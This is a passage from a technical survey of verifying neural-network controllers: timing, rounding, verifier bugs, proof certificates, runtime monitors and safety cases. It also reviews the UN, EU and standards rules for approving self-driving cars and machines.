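Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, turn this into a general test. They call a control envelope robust if, in every state, it permits at least one command that stays safe under any error up to a stated bound. One of their examples is also a robot approaching a wall. If the robot can only move forward, its envelope fails the test however small the error is.

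Some errors, such as delays or a flexing joint, are hard to describe with one number. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, compare the uncertain machine with a robust reference model and bound how far the two can drift apart. For the reversing robot, the reference could be an ideal robot with the same network and no speed error. If z is the difference between the two gaps, subtracting one equation from the other gives

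next z = 0.5 · z − 0.5 · e,

so z never exceeds 0.1 metres in either direction. The ideal robot stays at least 0.6 metres from the wall, and the real one therefore stays at least 0.5. Zenati and Aouf apply the idea to a robot arm and the Apollo lander. The bound still depends on assumptions about the uncertainty, so someone has to check those against the real machine.

### Timing

If the one-neuron robot makes a decision every T seconds, its distance from the half-metre line is multiplied by 1 − T each time, so it is safe even when decisions are as much as one second apart.

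A delay between reading the sensor and acting is more dangerous. Suppose decisions still come every half-second, but each takes effect half a second after the reading it is based on. From 2 metres, the robot stands still for the first half-second, and then the gap shrinks to 1.25, 0.5 and 0.125 metres over the next three half-seconds.

In this year's closed-loop competition, verification tools reached opposite verdicts on the same problem because they made different assumptions about timing. A network controls a pendulum that starts 57 to 67 degrees from upright and may be moving further away. The property requires the angle to be between 0 and 57 degrees (1 radian) from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. The network decides every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which assume each command is held until the next decision, all verified the property. Sasaki and colleagues report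 that immrax, which treats the network as acting continuously, found a violation. When the pendulum starts at the largest angle and speed, it is still more than 57 degrees from upright after half a second.

These verdicts are consistent because they concern different closed loops. The continuous controller reacts faster but fails, probably because it eases off while a held command would still be pushing the pendulum back, and so gets it inside the limit slightly later. A property that depends on such a small lag has little margin, so it would be sensible to prove it for a range of intervals instead of only for 0.05 seconds.

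Engineers can check the real machine by measuring the time from sensor reading to motor response while the computer is at its busiest. A dedicated chip makes this easier. Teuber and colleagues compiled their networks for configurable chips called FPGAs, and the compiler reported exact delays of 567 to 656 clock cycles. At 100 million cycles a second, that is under 7 microseconds.

### Rounding

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. The same sum in a different order, 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1, gives 1. Hardware that does many additions in parallel may change their order from run to run, so even a network with fixed weights can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

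Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic but unsound for the same network when a computer runs it with rounding. All the verifiers they tested failed on networks designed to expose this difference. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help if the machine still rounds. For an ordinary controller, the differences are usually tiny, and a proof with some margin can allow for them. The result is more worrying for a network from an untrusted supplier, who could exploit the difference.

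Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as an integer with the binary point in a set place, offers a way out because its rounding errors have a known limit. Teuber and colleagues use it to extend the envelope method to real hardware, with a guarantee that has no time limit:

1. Choose an error bound δ and show that the envelope is robust to errors up to δ.
2. Prove that in every state of the invariant, the network's command is still permitted after any error up to δ.
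3. Let a program choose how many bits each number gets, so that the rounding errors add up to at most δ.

The first step exposed a flaw in the cruise-control envelope from Teuber's earlier work with Mitsch and Platzer. That envelope let the car wait until only full braking would prevent a crash, so braking even slightly less could cause one. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved the new version safe. Verifying the network then took 9.3 minutes instead of 2. The two aircraft networks that had passed the earlier check also passed this one, in 27 and 19 minutes. They needed 42 bits per number when every number had the same length, so 32-bit single precision would not have been enough.

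The bound δ has to cover all sources of error combined. In the cruise-control study, rounding alone may use up all of δ, leaving no margin for imprecise brakes.

Another approach is to check the network's program code, including how it rounds numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on such code, allowing them 15 minutes per problem. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong.

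### Errors in the verifier

Specialised network verifiers have bugs too. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes one in an open-source tool. A routine checked in turn each way a network could violate its specification, but the last result could override the earlier ones. Suppose the wall robot must never command a speed above 2 m/s or below 0. For the network with the spike, such a routine would find the command of 4 m/s, then find no negative speeds, and report that no counterexample exists.

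In the 2026 competition for network verifiers, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues list 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The count includes "falsified" verdicts without a valid counterexample, so it doesn't show how many proofs were false. Still, the aircraft proofs rely on nnenum and would be worth repeating with another tool.

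The answers to the competition's problems usually aren't known in advance, so a false "verified" is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Test problems with known answers are better for finding bugs. Kaulen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, in which every problem has a counterexample, some deliberately hard to find, so a tool that answers "verified" to any of them probably has a bug.

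Rounding also complicates this, because the same input can violate a limit on one computer and narrowly satisfy it on another. As of this year, a counterexample counts against a tool that returned "verified" only if it violates the specification with no numerical tolerance in a fixed reference environment.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a "falsified" verdict by running the model on the counterexample. To make a "verified" verdict equally easy to check, the tool can output a certificate that a separate program, called a proof checker, confirms. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that verifiers are usually too complex to be proved correct, and that with certificates only the much simpler checker has to be.

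According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), a certificate is a tree of cases, with a way to combine the conditions in each case into an obvious contradiction. For example, to prove that the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1, the certificate must show that y > 1.5 leads to a contradiction in every case.

- **If x ≥ 0:** y = x and x ≤ 1, so 1.5 < y ≤ 1.
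- **If x ≤ 0:** y = −x and −x ≤ 1, so again 1.5 < y ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x and that neither line can be true. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found them.

Certificates for real networks can be enormous because they record every case the verifier split off, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Tools for producing and checking certificates are improving. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format and produces valid ones in the vast majority of cases. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions to keep rounding errors out of the check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for network verification that is itself proved correct.

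One can also prove the verification method correct inside a proof assistant. *TorchLean* (2026) does this for interval bounds in Lean, but work to rebuild all of α,β-CROWN in Lean was still in progress. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually, which would be a bigger improvement than another gain in speed.

A formally verified checker can still be wrong if its specification leaves something out. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents build verified checkers for general logic solvers. Tests with planted faults showed that one version of a checker still passed verification after its exit commands were swapped, which made it print "verified" every time it rejected a proof.

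### When something changes later

After an update, the engineer has to work out which parts of the argument still hold, whatever the law requires. A retrained network needs a new proof. A new computer needs new timing measurements and a new rounding bound, even if the weights are the same. If the brakes wear, the proof still holds as long as the measured error stays within its bound.

A new obstacle adds unsafe states that the old barrier certificate does not cover. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, the method first tries to adjust only the certificate. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains both for the box alone. It then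 works out where the machine can enter or leave the box and checks that no crossing can push the certificate's value above zero.

Sometimes the wall robot's controller has to change, not just its certificate. If someone puts a box 20 centimetres deep against the wall, the robot has to stop 0.7 metres from the wall to stay half a metre from the box. The old network drives the robot to 0.5 metres from the wall, so no certificate can prove that network safe.

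Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems with five new obstacles. The method succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The repaired controllers scored 16.2% lower on their tasks. The method assumes that the plant's equations haven't changed and that the machine's sensors have located the obstacle correctly. The machine also has to stay safe during the repair, which is easy for a mining vehicle that can stop and wait, but not for an aircraft. Lv and colleagues recommend using the method for lasting changes, and using runtime monitors for obstacles that soon disappear.

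### The case for checks during operation

Some changes give no warning. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023), Sifakis, who co-invented model checking, and Harel doubt that designers can foresee all such changes. They cite a list of 176 types of hazard for self-driving cars, and the traditional method would need a way to detect and counter each one. They describe a move towards runtime monitors that hand control to a simple, trusted backup until the controller recovers.

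Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how each critical part works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. But it is often feasible to check that a rule holds in the situations the machine actually encounters. For example, an ordinary navigation system can detect when a drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Sometimes changing how the machine will be used makes such a check possible. A driverless shuttle bus on its own track, for instance, doesn't need to recognise other traffic.

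Both papers accept that someone still has to verify the monitor and the backup before the machine runs. Sifakis and Harel add that the monitor must detect a problem early enough for the backup to prevent harm, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a guard can introduce hazards of its own.

The wall robot shows what has to be verified. Suppose a monitor with its own sensors reacts in 0.02 seconds and can brake the robot at 4 m/s². At speed v, the robot travels 0.02 · v + v²/8 metres before it stops, so the monitor brakes as soon as the gap falls to

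0.5 + 0.02 · v + v²/8.

If the robot with the faulty motor starts 2 metres from the wall, the monitor brakes at 51 centimetres and the robot stops at the limit. We can show this without knowing anything about the network. But the robot with the spike sets off at 4 m/s from 1.5005 metres and needs 2.08 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even though the monitor reacts immediately.

To catch the spike, the monitor has to check each command before it reaches the motor and replace any speed above the control envelope's limit of 2 · (d − 0.5) with zero. The monitor checks this rule only for the state its sensors report, whereas a verifier checks it for every state in the model. If the proof succeeds and its assumptions hold, the monitor never has to intervene. This matters for machines such as aircraft, because a monitor cannot keep them safe by stopping them.

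During operation, then, the monitor's main job is to watch the proof's assumptions.

| Assumption | Work before operation | Check during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Plant equations | Measure the error and include it in the proof | Compare each movement with the prediction |
| Timing | Measure the longest delay | Stop the machine if a decision is late |
| Arithmetic | Bound the rounding error | Confirm that the hardware and software are the approved versions |
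| Correct verifier | Check the certificate with an independent program | None |
| Operating domain | Define the permitted conditions | Detect when the machine leaves them |

The first of these checks would catch the faulty motor after one decision, when the gap is 1.2 metres instead of the predicted 1.25 and the robot is still a second and a half from breaking its limit.

Such checks work less well when the monitor depends on a camera. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had first detected 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so never predicted her path. A monitor that relied on the same software's output could have made the same mistake. Simple emergency braking partly avoids this problem, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current systems did nothing to prevent sideways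 collisions at junctions. They suggest several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down.

Work before deployment also makes later failure-free operation stronger evidence of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for some number of hours without failure, that evidence alone gives only about even odds that it will run for the same number again without failure. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, the same record makes ten times as many further failure-free hours likely. A small first fleet that needs 100,000 safe hours would then need 10,000 failure-free hours of testing. Engineers can't claim that confidence for a large network they don't understand, but they might be able to claim it for a simple monitor.

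## Getting approval for cars, factory machines and robots

Before running even a small first fleet, a maker usually has to convince an authority that it is safe, or at least sign a declaration that it is. By then, the evidence is often scattered across teams. One team might have a proof about the network, another brake measurements, and a third months of trial records. A safety case combines this evidence into one argument that states the claim, the evidence for it, why the evidence supports it, and which assumptions have to be true.

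### A safety case for a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries crates through a warehouse where people walk. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and every 0.1 seconds a small network turns that distance into a speed of up to 1.5 m/s. The top claim is that in this warehouse the moving robot hits a person at most once in 10,000 hours.

One part of the argument is that the network always leaves enough room to stop. Assume that the brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s every second, that people walk towards it at up to 1.6 m/s, and that the scanner reads at most 5 centimetres too long. At speed v the robot covers up to 0.1 · v + v²/4 metres before it stops, and the person covers up to 1.6 · (0.1 + v/2). Adding these and the scanner error, the network may command a speed v only if the scanner shows at least

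0.21 + 0.9 · v + 0.25 · v²

metres. At full speed that is 2.12 metres. An open-loop tool can prove that the network obeys this rule for every reading.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The network always leaves room to stop | Proof over all scanner readings | The figures for brakes, timing, walking speed and scanner error |
| The brakes, timing and scanner match those figures | Measurements on the real robot, fully loaded | The warehouse floor is like the test floor |
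| The scanner detects people | Trials with different clothing and postures | The trials are independent and typical |
| The robot notices when a figure no longer holds | Tests of the runtime monitor with planted faults | The planted faults resemble real ones |

The third row is the weakest. If the scanner detects a person in all of 3,000 trials, its miss rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But if people cross the robot's path ten times an hour, it could still miss one person every 100 hours. The top claim would need 300,000 trials without a miss, or a second detector that doesn't fail for the same reasons. The proof can't compensate for missed detections, because it assumes that the scanner has detected the person.

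Explanations do not have their own row in the table. If the scanner misses someone during the trials, an explanation might show that its software classified a dark coat as empty floor. The engineers would record this as the reason for a repair and then rerun the trials, because the explanation is not evidence that the scanner is free of other kinds of misses.

A good reviewer looks for weaknesses in the argument. For example, people sometimes run, and someone can step out from behind a shelf half a metre ahead of the robot. At that distance the rule allows only about 0.3 m/s, so the robot has to slow to that speed at every blind corner, or the warehouse has to remove the blind corners. Neither the proof nor the trials would have revealed this problem if everyone in the trials had walked up in plain view.

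### The UN rules for self-driving cars

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. The rules cover systems that do all the driving within a stated operating domain, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. They don't cover driver assistance, so they would not have settled the dispute over Tesla's statistics for its supervised system.

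Two UN texts on automated driving systems have much the same technical content. The first is UN Regulation No. 185. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, and that they recognise one another's approvals. The second, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether to put it into national law.

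Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object. The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. Early reports gave dates that were too soon. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force roughly a month away, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) put it in late July. The template needed only the vote in June, but it has no effect on the road until a country acts on it.

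#### What a manufacturer has to show

The car must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The rules don't set a numerical threshold for this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of one of the UN working papers, the phrase is a general concept and manufacturers should explain how they apply it. The document treats no single approach as better than another. Manufacturers may compare the car with a reference driver or with a description of good driving behaviour.

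The result of comparing a self-driving car with a human driver can depend on when the comparison starts. Waymo estimated that its car did better in the Santa Monica collision than a modelled driver would have. If the comparison had started a minute earlier, a careful human could have done better than the car, because they might already have slowed down for the school.

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding, tracking and fixing hazards from the first design until the last car is off the road. UN News reports that these systems must be audited. Regulators look at the company as well as the car because both will change. A regulator that approves one version of the software is also relying on the company to check the next one properly.

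Evidence about how the vehicle drives comes from simulation, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that, under the draft template, authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

Draft guidance fills in some of the detail. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposals from a meeting in the spring:

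- **Coverage:** The manufacturer can measure how much its tests cover by environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule. A footnote concedes that none of these is enough alone.
- **Confirmatory tests:** The assessor can choose scenarios inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it, and can run them in simulation.
- **Collisions during testing:** The manufacturer must find the root cause. If the system helped to cause the collision, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the cause.

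The last of these gives explanations a specific role in approval, because a developer who can't find out why a car braked late will struggle to show that they have fixed the cause.

The guidance is weaker on sample sizes. For tests of how a car falls back to a safe state, the drafters removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing the number of tests, and the guidance now encourages the manufacturer to justify its number in its own way. This is a loss because passing a small number of tests is little evidence that the car is safe.

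After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars and report safety problems, and each car must store data that investigators can use. These requirements partly compensate for the limits of testing before approval.

#### Do the rules ask for proof?

The UN rules for automated driving apparently do not require formal proof. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the contents of the draft template, and formal proof is not among them. It is also absent from the UN's account of the evidence that manufacturers must supply. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that in March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer could presumably include a proof in its safety case, for example that an emergency-braking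 rule always leaves enough distance. An assessor would then have to judge the proof's assumptions, which takes skills that few vehicle authorities have needed until now.

The drafters are working on a second phase, with proposals due by January 2029. Papers for their October meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), show that Japan wants to look at end-to-end systems. Its concerns are that nobody can see how such a system decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not find the root cause of an accident. Verification tools also work worst on these systems, so a regulator has the fewest alternatives for them if testing proves inadequate.

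A British paper at the same meeting found that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessments that match no requirement. If a requirement is not tested, the only evidence of compliance is the manufacturer's word. Basic definitions are also still undecided. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes a proposal in May to count animals as road users, to which some experts replied by asking whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

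The official guidance will also arrive late. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, more than a month after the regulation should take effect.

#### Britain and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approving a vehicle in Britain, while the Act adds British authorisation, operator licensing and supervision of vehicles in use. Much of the detail still has to come in secondary legislation.

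In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. Inside Global Tech noted in May that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and verification. It is also proposing to drop rules that make no sense without a driver, such as the requirement to display the selected gear. A company can therefore put a driverless car on an American road before any federal official has read its safety case, although states may impose their own conditions.

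### Factory machines and robots in the EU

Most machines reach the EU market on the manufacturer's own declaration that they meet the safety requirements. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive. It lists a few products that must always be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the job. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

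A safety function protects people, for example by stopping a blade or a wheel. Many warehouse robots have a conventional safety scanner that cuts the motor regardless of what the route-planning software commands. A network that only plans routes in such a robot does not ensure a safety function, so the special assessment does not apply to it. The assessment probably does not apply to Altendorf's saw either, as long as its hand detection counts as assistance and the ordinary guard stays on. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep neural networks out of safety functions, which is sensible while networks are hard to verify.

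#### Does a frozen model count?

Nearly all networks in machines today stop learning before they leave the factory. People disagree about whether such a network has "self-evolving behaviour", and whether its maker needs a notified body depends on the answer.

On the narrow reading, a system is self-evolving only if it changes by itself during use, so a frozen network is not self-evolving. The regulation's general principles support this reading because they require manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise after sale from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour.

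On the broad reading, the behaviour evolved during training instead of being written by a programmer, and this makes it risky. Supporters of this reading can point out that hardly anyone would let a safety function keep learning in a factory. If the category covered only machines that do this, it would include almost no products, and it would be odd for lawmakers to create a special procedure for them.

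The narrow reading is closer to the wording, but the broad one better reflects the danger. Freezing a network makes it possible to verify but doesn't make it safe, as the wall robot with the spike shows. A manufacturer who is unsure which reading applies should ask a notified body early, since a wrong guess could delay a finished product.

A frozen model has to meet the regulation's safety requirements on either reading. For machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy, these include staying within a defined task and movement space, recording data about safety-related decisions, and allowing people to correct the machine at any time. Reachability analysis or a barrier certificate can prove claims such as "the robot never leaves its movement space", although the regulation doesn't require a proof.

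Legged robots are harder to approve because safety rules for machines generally assume that cutting the power makes a machine safe. A humanoid that loses power while walking falls over, possibly onto someone. To stop safely, it has to make a controlled movement, such as kneeling. If a neural network controls that movement, the network is part of the safety function.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on "high-risk" AI. These duties cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but they don't include formal proof. In the Act's original form, an AI safety component of a machine is high-risk if machinery law requires a third-party assessment. The dispute about frozen models therefore affects the high-risk duties too, because a model that doesn't need assessment by a notified body may also be exempt from them.

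The AI Act's duties for AI in products were to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest, in its Digital Omnibus on AI package. ERTICO lists the package's entry into force among its 2026 news. Machine builders had also campaigned for the Machinery Regulation alone to govern their products. They can check the final text for the date and for whether the AI Act still applies to machinery directly. The delay doesn't affect the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027.

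### What the technical standards require

Laws usually leave the engineering detail to standards, and those contain little guidance on how to show that a neural network is safe. For cars, the most relevant standard is ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* describes its scope as guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving. The contents page reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* lists an example of validation by computing collision rates. An annex covers AI safety, but it is marked "informative", which means it contains advice and no requirements.

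ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for a structured argument that each AI component meets its safety requirements, supported by evidence from the data, training and tests. Formal methods can also provide evidence, but developers can comply without them.

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, and its second part, published in 2023, is devoted to formal methods. This makes it the standard closest to the tools that compete in VNN-COMP. It describes how to state and check robustness properties but does not set the size of disturbance that a network must withstand, so someone else has to set that threshold.

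ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, covers AI in safety functions of any kind. It is a technical report, so nobody can be certified against it. It sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. A small controller with a proof has a fair chance of being in the second group, while a large vision network could easily be in the third.

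IEC 61511 governs the systems that shut down chemical plants and refineries when something goes wrong. It was written for conventional logic and has no method for qualifying a trained network. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, recommends formal methods for the most critical software but advises against using AI to correct faults at any safety level above the lowest. A plant can let a network adjust pumps and valves for efficiency while a separate, conventional system controls shutdown. This arrangement would suit CERN's cooling towers.

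Aviation is more open to proof. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, has let developers use formal methods in place of some tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied with Collins Aerospace how such methods could support the approval of neural networks, and in November 2025 it published its first draft rules on trustworthy AI. The draft covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA has left fully autonomous decision models, such as one that flies an aircraft unsupervised, for later.

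Because there are so many partial standards, "certified" can mean very different things. A certificate for a driverless tractor, for example, might cover the whole vehicle on public roads, only its emergency-stop circuit on one fenced site, or only the company's development process and no vehicle at all. A buyer should read the certificate itself for the standard, software version, operating domain and excluded functions, because a press release seldom gives all four.

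### Flexible safety cases or fixed pass marks

Carmakers and consumer advocates have both criticized the UN's approach. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported adopting the template but told NHTSA that the human-driver standard lacks objective criteria. It wants measurable results in defined scenarios. Consumer Reports (2026) also asks for objective criteria. In its survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" that driverless cars would have to pass.

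Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about who should check safety cases. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to assess each one, since otherwise it could become an "unreviewed self-attestation". The Alliance replies that rules about a company's internal processes don't set a minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers are also subjective and may lack the technical ability to judge these systems. The last point is fair today, but it is a reason to train reviewers rather than do without them.

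The case for flexibility is strong because a slow campus shuttle and a motorway lorry face different hazards, and one list of tests would suit neither. Developers can also tune a car to pass any published list, since the list is finite. A safety case has to address the hazards of the particular machine, including any that the regulator never thought of.

But the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A fixed pass mark makes it harder for people to persuade themselves that a system is safe. It also lets outsiders compare products, and lets a regulator act without first winning an argument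 about methodology.

The Alliance overstates one of its objections. The draft template requires that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which the Alliance calls unachievable because of hidden objects, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. But the rule only forbids causing collisions, so a system can be involved in a collision without breaking it. The safe-distance rule that Maierhofer and colleagues formalised for German motorways, with its exception for recent cut-ins, shows how a precise rule can separate the two. The Alliance's objection that a federal standard can't simply refer to American traffic laws is stronger, because those laws differ from state to state and often call for judgement.

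The best approach is probably for regulators to set fixed thresholds for whatever they can measure, such as braking distance or the detection of pedestrians at night, and ask for an independently reviewed safety case for everything else. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the new rules a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

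Formal verification could improve fixed approval requirements by letting a regulator prescribe a property instead of a list of tests, such as that a warehouse robot never commands a speed from which it can't stop within the measured gap. A developer couldn't tune a network to pass without giving it the property, because the proof covers every sensor reading. This would work only for components with few inputs, and the regulator would also have to prescribe the assumptions, because they can change the result. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, assuming a slightly stronger pull-up by the pilot turned a failed check into a passed one.
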